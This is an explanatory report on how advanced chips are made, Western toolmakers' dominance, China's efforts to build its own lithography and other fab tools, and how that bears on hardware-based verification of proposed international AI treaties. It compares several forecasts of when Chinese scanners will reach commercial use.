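# China's domestic chipmaking tools and the verification of AI treaties

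## How AI chips are made and why treaty plans rely on a few toolmakers

China buys more chipmaking machinery than any other country. Factories called fabs use these machines to make chips on thin discs of silicon (wafers). The machines lay down films of material, print circuit patterns on them, carve the patterns out and check the result. A handful of firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply nearly all of the advanced machines. Since 2019 their governments have barred exports of more and more of the best machines to China, and Chinese firms, with heavy state backing, have been working on replacements.

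China's effort to build its own chipmaking tools usually comes up in discussions of trade and military competition, but it also bears on arms control for AI. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI, often because they fear that such systems could escape human control. Nobody has yet agreed to such limits, but any party to them would want to know whether the others were cheating. The drafters propose to check by looking at hardware, since training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than software or ideas.

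One such draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. It would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) For new chips, it would require monitoring of production from the first fabrication step onwards, and a halt to production wherever monitoring is not feasible. These rules assume that nobody can set up a chip factory unnoticed, an assumption based on how chips are made.

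### From wafer to chip

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers. A fab builds the stack from the bottom up by repeating the same short cycle on a wafer. The whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide from the Dutch lithography company ASML.

The cycle starts with a deposition machine, which covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor, depending on the film's purpose. The most precise of these machines add one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine then coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes wherever light strikes it.

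The wafer now goes into a lithography scanner, which projects the circuit pattern for one layer from a mask onto the silicon, shrinking the image with its optics. The usual kind of resist becomes soluble where light hits it, and a developer washes those areas away to leave a stencil. An etch machine then cuts through the openings into the film underneath, usually with reactive gases, and must stop at a precise depth. At some layers, an ion implanter then fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab then strips off the leftover resist.

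Between and after these steps, metrology machines measure line widths and film thicknesses and check that the new layer lines up with the one below, while inspection machines look for defects. Outsiders tend to overlook these machines, but without them engineers could not tell which of several hundred earlier steps had gone wrong. The wafer then goes back for its next film.

After the last layer is finished, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips. An AI chip then goes to a packaging plant, which mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of treaty enforcement from the Existential Risk Observatory, counts three firms that make this memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and says TSMC of Taiwan dominates the packaging.

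### Immersion DUV and EUV

Lithography limits how small everything else can be. ASML gives the rule, the Rayleigh criterion, in one line:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, so larger and better lenses raise it. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and cannot physically go below 0.25.

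Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners of the kind that matter here use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Immersion DUV adds a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water the numerical aperture could not exceed 1, and with it the best optics reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. At the physical floor this gives

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm. Their optics are weaker, with a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard models, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it:

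0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

Real machines come close to these limits. The product page for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, an immersion scanner, gives a resolution of 38 nm, and Environmental Expert's directory entry for an ASML EUV scanner, *Model TWINSCAN NXE*, gives 13 nm. Both figures are feature sizes, meaning the width of one line in a row where the gaps are as wide as the lines, so an immersion scanner can print, at best, one line every 76 nm.

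Despite EUV's advantages, only ASML sells the machines, because they are so hard to build. Nearly every material, including glass and air, absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each made of more than a hundred precisely controlled layers. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026.

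### How multipatterning reaches 7 nm

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a "node" and label it with a length (28 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), but the number no longer corresponds to any particular dimension on the chip. The finest metal wires on a 7 nm chip are around 20 nm wide, with gaps of about the same width. An EUV scanner can print these wires in a single exposure, but an immersion scanner needs multipatterning, which means exposing or processing one layer several times to get features finer than a single exposure allows. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production this way in 2018, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses multipatterning to make 7 nm chips without EUV today.

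The straightforward method splits the pattern between masks. If the pattern were a comb with teeth too close together to print at once, the first mask would print teeth 1, 3 and 5, and the fab would etch them. The fab would then recoat the wafer and use a second mask to put teeth 2, 4 and 6 in the gaps. Semiconductor Engineering's 2016 article *7nm lithography choices* says two masks reduce the spacing by about 30 percent, not the ideal 50 percent, so some 7 nm layers may need three.

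The other method uses a single exposure for the fine lines and leaves the rest to deposition and etch. Imagine the wafer sliced through and seen from the side:

1. The scanner prints a row of ridges, one every 76 nm, and an etch step trims each ridge to a width of 19 nm.
2. A deposition machine lays an even 19 nm coat over everything: the tops of the ridges, their sides and the floor between them.
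3. An etcher removes the coat from the flat surfaces only, so that it survives as thin upright walls on both sides of each ridge.
4. A last etch removes the ridges and leaves the walls.

Two walls now stand where there was one ridge. Each wall is 19 nm wide, with one every 38 nm. The fab can treat the walls as new ridges and halve the spacing again. It still needs more exposures to cut the long parallel lines into useful pieces.

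Multipatterning takes a lot of extra work. In 2016, ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion alone, compared with 9 with EUV alone. ASML was trying to sell EUV at the time, and its count presumably covers only the finest layers. *7nm Fab Challenges*, in Semiconductor Engineering, gives a fuller count of more than 80 passes for a 7 nm chip made with immersion, compared with about 50 for a 28 nm chip. Each added pass requires more coating, etching and measuring, so multipatterning shifts much of the burden from the scanner to the other machines. A country that wants to make 7 nm chips without EUV therefore needs very good deposition, etch and metrology tools as well as a good scanner.

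The passes also have to line up. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layers below it. If the lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide and the second mask lands 3 nm off to one side, the gaps next to each new line measure 17 nm and 23 nm, and the wires no longer behave alike. ASML cut the overlay error of its immersion scanners from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm and then to 1 nm, according to Raaijmakers, in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. Resolution hardly changed, because the wavelength and the water stayed the same. Two immersion scanners can therefore have the same resolution while only one is accurate enough for 7 nm. News reports that credit a new Chinese scanner with a node but give no overlay figure leave out information needed to judge the claim.

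Extra passes also lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a made-up example where every pass spoils one chip in 200, 78 percent of the chips work after 50 passes and 67 percent after 80. Real defects are less evenly spread, but the trend is the same, and a fab with less reliable machines loses far more chips.

High-volume manufacturing means steady commercial production at usable yield, which is much harder to achieve than a working prototype. For example, AI Futures Project dates the first EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial to 2006, but commercial production did not start until 2019. In 2016, ASML's EUV scanners could process 75 wafers an hour and were available only 70 to 80 percent of the time. Chipmakers wanted a light source about three times as bright before they would rely on EUV.

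### The suppliers and the export controls

Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for these machines. They are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. His testimony, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), puts their share of the market for advanced tools at 100 percent. He was arguing for tighter controls, and a flat 100 percent deserves some caution, but nobody disputes the concentration in lithography.

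| Machine or input | Main suppliers outside China |
| --- | --- |
| EUV scanners | ASML, alone |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML (98.7 percent of the market in 2024), Nikon of Japan |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Etch | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA, Applied Materials |
| Photoresist | JSR and Fujifilm of Japan |
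| Scanner optics and lasers | Zeiss and Trumpf of Germany, Cymer of the United States (which ASML owns) |

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV scanner to China, and no EUV scanner has gone there since. In October 2022 the United States widened its own controls to many other machines for advanced chips, and tightened them in the following two years. Japan and the Netherlands adopted somewhat looser controls. In mid-2026 the Dutch rules still allowed the export of one 7 nm-capable immersion model, the NXT:1980Di. China also already has a large fleet of imported scanners that foreign engineers help maintain.

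### Why a few toolmakers could reveal a country's chips

Supplier-based verification uses foreign suppliers' sales, service and location records to infer how many chips a state can make. It relies on there being few suppliers. ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners, and a state that wanted to do without it would have to reproduce the work of thousands of specialised firms, which would be difficult, especially in secret.

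The machines are also easy to count. An EUV scanner costs up to nearly $400 million, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the US think tank IAPS, and McGuire says that one scanner fills three Boeing 747s. Machines like this are not bought or sold casually. They also need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so the maker's records give a rough count of the machines, where they are and whether they are running.

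The census gives a ceiling on output, because a scanner can expose only so many wafers an hour and each wafer needs a known minimum number of exposures. ASML's NXT:1980Fi, which handles 330 wafers an hour, would make about 2.9 million exposures a year if it never stopped. At 34 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 85,000 wafers of 7 nm chips. No fab gets near that figure, so the ceiling is loose. It also doesn't show whether the scanner was used for AI processors or phone chips. But a cheat cannot exceed it without more scanners, which is what a treaty partner most wants to know.

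Koopmanschap and Barten also base their argument on the concentration of the supply chain. They judge that a covert fab, one that a state hides from the other parties, could not produce frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. Their argument depends heavily on the supply chain staying concentrated in the coming years, which they expect but give little evidence for. They also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

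In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

### Denying machines and accounting for them

One way treaty plans use the toolmakers is to have their governments block exports of machines to states that might misuse them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but not for sales of the machines that make them. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and the council must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or quit the agreement.

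The other use is accounting, which lets a state keep its machines but tracks how many there are and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) sketches this by analogy with nuclear inspections. Toolmakers and fabs would both report their stocks of cutting-edge machines. Monitors would watch procurement and perhaps the gates of the few key suppliers, and inspectors would search fabs for undeclared machines.

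Some plans include both controls and monitoring. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), sort the items to control into tiers and propose tagging them and keeping custody records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on equipment separately from surveillance and inspection of fabs.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and only two include export controls on fab equipment. These counts understate the toolmakers' importance, because any plan to track chips from known fabs assumes that there are no unknown ones. The strongest reason to believe this today is that a few firms dominate the supply of chipmaking machines.

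The two uses can also conflict. Denial gives a state a reason to build its own machines, and once it has them, it no longer needs foreign suppliers, whose records could have accounted for its machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some critics of the controls make this argument. The same document gives a reason to discount it. In 2014, years before the EUV block, Beijing set the goal of a world-leading position in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Controls have probably sped up an effort that was already under way. How much a treaty would lose if the effort succeeds depends on which of the two uses it relied on.

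### What "all-domestic" has to mean

An all-domestic toolchain is one whose machines, key components and materials are all made in the country that uses them. The toolchain is everything a fab needs, including etchers and metrology tools as well as the scanner, the lenses, lasers, vacuum pumps and power supplies inside the machines, and the materials the machines consume. The tiers that Al Ramiah and colleagues drew up for export control are a useful checklist. They include scanner optics, design software, mask blanks, process gases, photoresist, the quartz parts inside process chambers and the machines that bond chips together.

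No country passes this strict test for advanced chips, not even the Netherlands. The Dutch firm ASML gets its optics from Zeiss and its light sources from Cymer, and McGuire says that ASML's advanced machines depend on parts that only US firms make. The strictness is still useful for a treaty, because suppliers abroad can refuse to sell any foreign item left in the line or can keep a record of it.

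Most Chinese production lines described as domestic use Chinese machines with foreign parts. McGuire testified that Chinese toolmakers kept buying subcomponents from allied countries after the United States had cut most of them off, and that Japan was one of the two largest sources. China also has a gap in materials. AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share of the photoresists used in DUV scanners below 1 percent. Assembling a scanner is a real achievement for a Shanghai firm, but if a Chinese fab runs that scanner on Japanese resist, the Japanese government could still stop the line.

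Testing a claim about a domestic chip requires knowing the node, which of the machines are Chinese, whose parts and materials they use, and whether the line is in high-volume manufacturing or on trial. McGuire's rough estimate in late 2025, based on a newspaper report, was that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably manage only 90 nm, a node that dates from 2004. SMIC was making 7 nm chips at the time, but on a line full of imported machines.

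Chinese specialists also draw these distinctions. In an article in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, academics and executives of firms including the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC proposed targets that AI Futures Project quotes in translation. The targets are a self-controlled production system at 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm, and a fully domestic line that has reached "trial operation" at 7 nm.

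## The case that foreign toolmakers will stay indispensable into the 2030s

Many people in the lithography business expect Chinese fabs to depend on foreign scanners until well into the 2030s. They accept that some Chinese firms have already built scanners, but doubt that these machines will soon be accurate and reliable enough for fabs to make advanced chips commercially. If they are right, treaty partners could track most of the growth in China's advanced chip output through foreign suppliers' records for roughly another decade.

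The best-known estimate comes from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who said in an interview that China was 10 to 15 years behind (Shilov, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, December 2024). He repeated the figure on a podcast in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He said the real gap included optics, the light source, precise control and the ability to run stably for years. Frank Rohmund, who heads the chip business of the German optics maker Zeiss, called 15 years to a Chinese EUV machine a "reasonable estimate" but added that China's progress was hard to gauge (권, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*, 2026).

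These figures are hard to use. A country that is 15 years behind may need five years to catch up, or thirty, but 快科技's headline presented Fouquet's estimate of the lag as the time China still needs. His figure did not change in two years, so either China only kept pace with ASML or nobody had measured the gap. Both men also argue against cutting China off further, which is easier to argue if China is far behind.

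### What counts as success

AI Futures Project, a US non-profit that forecasts AI development, makes the most explicit version of the case in a June 2026 forecast written with The Substrate, which analyses China's AI chip industry. They estimate when Chinese immersion scanners will enter large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, and when Chinese EUV scanners will do so at 5 nm or better. A machine that prints a few working chips under controlled conditions would not meet this standard.

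The strict milestone makes sense given how many announcements have come to nothing. In December 2023 a shareholder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, posted that the firm had achieved a 28 nm machine, but the post soon disappeared. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source was ever found for March 2025 reports that Huawei would start trial EUV production that year. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the US think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about rumours of 5 nm capability. False announcements are poor evidence of how fast the real work is going, but they are a good reason to wait for wafers before accepting a claim.

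The milestone still doesn't require an all-domestic toolchain, since a Chinese scanner with imported lenses and resist could meet it. Under the forecast's own assumptions, its dates are therefore the earliest at which China could stop relying on foreign suppliers altogether.

### ASML's history as a yardstick

The forecast uses ASML's experience to estimate how long each step takes. Most of the dates below are from its appendix.

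| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1988 | Nikon delivers the first DUV machine to fabs for research |
| 1991 | ASML ships its first commercial DUV machine, with 248 nm light |
| 1997 | A consortium, EUV LLC, starts commercial EUV development; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 1998 | ASML ships its first commercial 193 nm machine |
| 2004 | ASML ships its first immersion scanner, the XT:1250i |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships EUV demonstration machines |
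| 2009 | ASML ships the NXT:1950i, the first of its core immersion line |
| 2010 | ASML completes its first full EUV prototype, the NXE:3100 |
| 2015 | ASML ships the NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner capable of 7 nm |
| 2017 | ASML starts shipping the NXE:3400B, its first EUV scanner for high-volume production |
| 2018 | TSMC starts commercial 7 nm production with immersion |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC start using EUV commercially, at 7 nm |
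| 2020 | TSMC starts commercial 5 nm production with EUV |

In both immersion and EUV lithography, the first machine came long before a useful one. In a company history, ASML (2004) called the XT:1250i, an immersion scanner, "pre-production". Its numerical aperture was 0.85, far below the 1.35 of later immersion scanners, and the water improved its depth of focus but did not let it print finer lines than the dry model. Immersion took another 14 years to reach 7 nm production, and EUV took 14 years to get from the first demonstration machine to 5 nm.

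ASML also lost time on ideas that failed. For example, it experimented with 157 nm light but could not find a suitable photoresist, ASML writes in the same history.

### The four date ranges

The industry-level method adds the time the world's chip industry took to develop a technology to the year China started. For immersion, the end point is TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, 30 years after Nikon's research machine and 27 years after ASML's first commercial DUV machine. The forecast adds the 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, and the 27 years to 2011, when SMEE had its first 248 nm machine.

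By the same method, EUV took 23 years, from the 1997 consortium to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. The count for China could start in 2015, when the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set EUV as a goal, or in 2021, after Huawei had lost access to TSMC and turned to supporting domestic toolmakers.

The product-level method matches China's best current machine to the ASML machine it most resembles, then adds the time ASML needed to advance from there. For immersion, the forecast equates a 28 nm prototype that SMIC was testing in 2025, made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm founded in 2022, with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a 7 nm-capable scanner, and TSMC was making 7 nm chips three years after that. For EUV, the forecast equates the Chinese prototype that Reuters reported in 2025 with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, and so counts 14 or 12 years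 from those machines to 2020.

| Milestone | Method | Earlier date | Later date | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry-level | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2035 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Product-level | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 | 2034.5 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry-level | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2041 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product-level | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 | 2038 |

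AI Futures Project concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion lithography and the late 2030s for EUV, and that expecting either in the 2020s requires strong justification.

### Suppliers and fabs

All of this assumes that China will move at about ASML's pace. There are several reasons to expect slower progress that involve the firms around the scanner maker.

Some of ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss and Trumpf, already led the world before EUV work began. ASML bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. It also bought Cymer in 2013 and owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. So a Chinese scanner maker has to find other suppliers or create them. Many of the Chinese candidates grew out of universities and state institutes and lack decades of experience making parts commercially.

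Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that Beijing RSLaser shipped China's first high-power excimer laser, the type that lights DUV scanners, in 2018, but that its 193 nm prototype is aimed at 90 nm and 65 nm tools. A scanner works in tandem with a coater track, the machine that applies and develops the resist. The article says that Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the coater track market in 2022 and that its Chinese rival Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class.

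EUV's light source, optics, masks and exposure environment each took about ten years to get near production quality, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm. At that pace, a country would need about a decade to develop all four at once, and far longer to develop them one after another. AI Futures Project considers it an open question whether China can work on them in parallel, and notes that one late component can delay the whole machine.

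Toolmakers also need fabs willing to run unfinished machines on real wafers, because that is how their engineers learn what goes wrong. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep EUV development going through more than a decade without commercial production. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team".

Chinese fabs have mostly not wanted to work with domestic scanner makers. SMEE built a 90 nm scanner in 2011 and has sold hardly any. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". An ASML scanner gives better yield and processes more wafers an hour, so a fab that can get one has little reason to choose anything else. Chinese fabs may also be weaker partners when they do cooperate. Their engineers have less experience in telling whether the scanner or some other step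 spoiled a wafer, and low yields at the most advanced nodes leave fewer good wafers to learn from.

The Japanese firm Nikon shows how much customers' choices can matter. Nikon released an immersion scanner, the NSR-S609B, in 2006, two years after ASML's first. According to Nikon's *Semiconductor Lithography Systems*, a later model, the NSR-S635E, is meant for 5 nm node processes. Yet Nikon had only 1.3 percent of the immersion market in 2024. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, says Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but still cannot get into advanced fabs. The engineer attributes ASML's advantage to a stream of data from its installed machines, which ASML uses to improve the next model and which even the fabs running the machines cannot see. The essay rejects estimates that China will match the restricted immersion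 scanners by 2030.

The essay offers little public evidence for the data argument, which depends on fabs being able to choose their toolmaker. Nikon lost customers who could buy from ASML. If Chinese fabs can no longer buy from ASML, a domestic toolmaker gains customers and data. The essay also draws this conclusion and opposes a US bill that would stop sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China.

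The fabs' reluctance has already weakened. SMIC wants to make its chips entirely on Chinese equipment, and Beijing's chipmakers are pushing for this even with some loss of quality and efficiency, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Chinese fabs have bought many more domestic etch and deposition machines since the export controls began. AI Futures Project acknowledges the shift, but it had little information on how widely SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's scanner, or for which layers. The argument about suppliers therefore looks stronger than the one about reluctant customers, at least for EUV.

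Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China could demonstrate a homegrown EUV system once but is unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade, according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026).

### The UBS assessment

In September 2026, UBS analysts led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies said they expected China to reach high-volume production of immersion systems in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, but thought a Chinese EUV alternative unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Using patents, they judged China's light sources and lasers to be about as mature as ASML's were in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top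 tool this decade*.

The two forecasts nearly agree on EUV, since fifteen years from 2026 is 2041, the midpoint of the industry-level range. UBS puts China further behind than the AI Futures Project does. The latter compared the 2025 prototype with ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008. But patents in two subsystems are a narrow basis for judging a whole scanner, and a patent doesn't prove that a part will survive years of continuous use.

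The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts for immersion lithography are several years apart, but they measure different milestones. 信報's *半導體丨瑞銀:中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備* describes the UBS milestone as the capacity to mass-produce the scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* adds that Chinese chipmakers would begin using them to make chips. Neither article specifies a node. AI Futures Project's milestone is large-scale commercial production at 7 nm, which requires a much more accurate scanner and a fab that has learned to use it.

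ASML's history shows how both forecasts could be right. ASML took five years, the upper end of the UBS range, to go from a pre-production immersion scanner in 2004 to the NXT:1950i in 2009. The NXT:1950i could reach 22 nm with double patterning, but a scanner capable of 7 nm took six more years, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. China could therefore be making immersion scanners in quantity by 2031 and still need ASML's for new 7 nm capacity. The forecasts conflict, though, if UBS meant scanners good enough for 7 nm.

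The UBS analysts also doubt that anyone outside China will use the Chinese machines, because of regulation and because their yield and throughput will probably be lower. The Chinese government might accept those shortcomings if it wanted more 7 nm chips at any price.

### How much the base rates can bear

AI Futures Project leaves Nikon out of its reference class for immersion lithography because ASML has almost the whole market. For EUV, it includes only ASML, since Nikon and Canon "stumbled". A timeline based only on the winner estimates when China would succeed, assuming it does. Counting the two failures would add a real chance that China succeeds much later or never. The failures are an imperfect guide, however, because Nikon and Canon had to persuade customers who could buy from ASML, while Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV machines from anyone. Most arguments for faster progress start from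 China being a latecomer working from a known design, and the reference class contains no such case.

The estimate depends heavily on which gap is paired with which start date. Pairing the 27-year gap with SMEE's founding gives 2029, and pairing the 30-year gap with its first 248 nm machine gives 2041, a range twice as wide as the published 2032 to 2038. The published pairing for 2038 compares like with like, since both start dates are for a first DUV machine. The pairing for 2032 is weaker because Nikon had a finished machine in 1988, whereas SMEE in 2002 was a new company with nothing to sell. The paper includes a related caveat, that ASML began as a spin-off from Philips with years of research behind it and SMEE started closer to scratch. Both points suggest that 2032 is too early an estimate based on the history, though China could still move faster than earlier toolmakers did.

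One simple check supports using ASML's pace as a yardstick for China's. ASML took 13 years to get from its first 248 nm machine to its first immersion scanner. Thirteen years after SMEE's 248 nm machine was 2024, and SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion scanner by September 2025. A company other than SMEE built that scanner, so the match may be luck, but it doesn't suggest that China was moving much faster than ASML did.

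The forecast then treats the midpoint of each range as its median, as if China were equally likely to arrive before or after that date. The method doesn't justify this, because the ends of each range come from two choices of dates, with no probability attached to either. The range for EUV at product level is only two years wide because it reflects a single doubt, whether the Chinese prototype resembles a machine of 2006 or one of 2008. It leaves out the much larger doubt about whether China will take as long as ASML did. Both methods also use the same end points and rely on the comparison with ASML, so their agreement on the mid-2030s is weaker support than it looks.

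Reuters reported in July 2026 that a state-owned Shanghai company had begun producing immersion scanners, with about five planned for the year, compared with roughly 130 from ASML. AI Futures Project had expected a Chinese production model similar to the NXT:1950i of 2009 to arrive in 2027. If the new machines are already that good, the same calculation gives a product-level range of 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before.

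The paper calls its models simple and says that other considerations should adjust the dates. It describes the help that Chinese engineers will get from AI systems as a large uncertainty and says solid information on Yuliangsheng is hard to find. It lists reasons to expect faster and slower progress but does not combine them into a final date. It says that SMIC putting many Yuliangsheng scanners into its production lines would be much more important evidence than another announcement from SMEE.

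## The case that China will have its own tools within a few years

Optimists about China's toolmakers think they can develop advanced lithography machines faster than ASML did. Chinese engineers already know that EUV works, which ASML had to find out for itself. They can also take apart ASML's older machines, and they work alongside people who helped design them. Their government will pay for tools that no private buyer would choose. The optimists' best example so far is Yuliangsheng, which had an immersion scanner on trial at SMIC about three years after its founding. They think China could be making its own immersion scanners in quantity by about 2030 and have a working EUV machine around the same time.

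### Dates between 2028 and 2031

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2026. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether China would have fully domestic DUV by 2030, he answered, "I think for sure." He also expected China to have working EUV tools by then, but did not think it could make many of them. He guessed that China could build about 100 DUV machines a year, compared with hundreds at ASML, and called the guess "a shot in the dark".

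Patel was less sure about the rest of the toolchain, and said only that a fully domestic chip supply chain by 2030 was "possible". He said Chinese firms still buy some parts from Japan and would have to make their own lenses and stages (the moving platforms that carry the wafer and mask). He didn't say which DUV machines he meant. An old dry scanner for 90 nm chips and an immersion scanner for 7 nm chips both count as DUV, and only the second matters much for AI.

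The guess of 100 machines in 2030 is high but not absurd. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports plans for about 20 domestic immersion scanners in 2027. Output would have to grow by about 70 percent a year for three years to reach 100.

The dates given for Chinese EUV come from people close to the work. In December 2025, Reuters reported on a secret EUV project in Shenzhen, in an investigation reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. Two people told Reuters that the government wanted working chips from the project's prototype by 2028, while others close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026 and promises to bring it to market in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). The prototype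 light source now produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

None of these EUV dates is for high-volume manufacturing. Patel said that ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. If a Chinese machine reaches that first stage in 2030, the same delay would put mass production in 2035 to 2037. AI Futures Project calculated 2037 to 2039 from ASML's product history. Patel and the sceptics are therefore only about two years apart on EUV, and they disagree mainly about immersion scanners.

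### RAND's two questions

In October 2024 the US think tank RAND posted two questions on its crowd-forecasting site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped write them to find out how far US export controls would push China towards building its own chipmaking machines. She planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts.

The immersion question, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), had a deadline of 1 January 2026 and required a scanner that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. The EUV question, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), had a deadline of 1 January 2030 and required 90 wafers an hour. RAND set both thresholds at roughly half the speed of ASML's latest models and excluded machines used only for research or demonstration. When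 forecasting closed at the end of November 2024, the crowd gave immersion a 37 percent chance and EUV a 45 percent chance.

The forecasters gave China nearly even odds of having an EUV scanner by 2030, which is more optimistic than Patel's view. But RAND did not score them, so they had less reason than usual to be careful. The forecast's criteria also set no requirements for overlay, node or yield, and no limit on foreign parts. A fast Chinese scanner with Japanese lenses would count, even if it could not line up the layers of a 7 nm chip.

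The immersion deadline passed while SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine, so the answer to that question is no. *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (RAND, May 2026) compares the crowd with an expert workshop that used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had. Only the immersion question had come due by then, so the experts presumably gave it less than 37 percent. One resolved question is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but this one doesn't support the faster dates.

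### What China's own industry asked for

"Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system", by Chinese academics and chip executives, appeared in the February 2026 issue of *Science & Technology Review*. According to the South China Morning Post, the article credits China with breakthroughs in EUV lasers, optics and wafer stages, and says China must solve the problem of combining them during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. It calls for the government to draw up plans at once for creating a Chinese ASML.

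The article's targets are stable production at 14 nm and a trial line at 7 nm. AI Futures Project takes the 14 nm target to imply commercial Chinese immersion scanners and the 7 nm target to imply prototypes. This is plausible, though in the translation only the 7 nm target explicitly requires an entirely domestic line. AI Futures Project adds that such progress would put large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, at the early end of its own ranges.

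These people run the firms that would have to do the work, and they hope for no more than a trial line at 7 nm. Patel's "for sure" is therefore believable if he meant domestic scanners for 28 nm or perhaps 14 nm, but much less believable if he meant mass production of 7 nm chips.

### How much faster than ASML China would have to be

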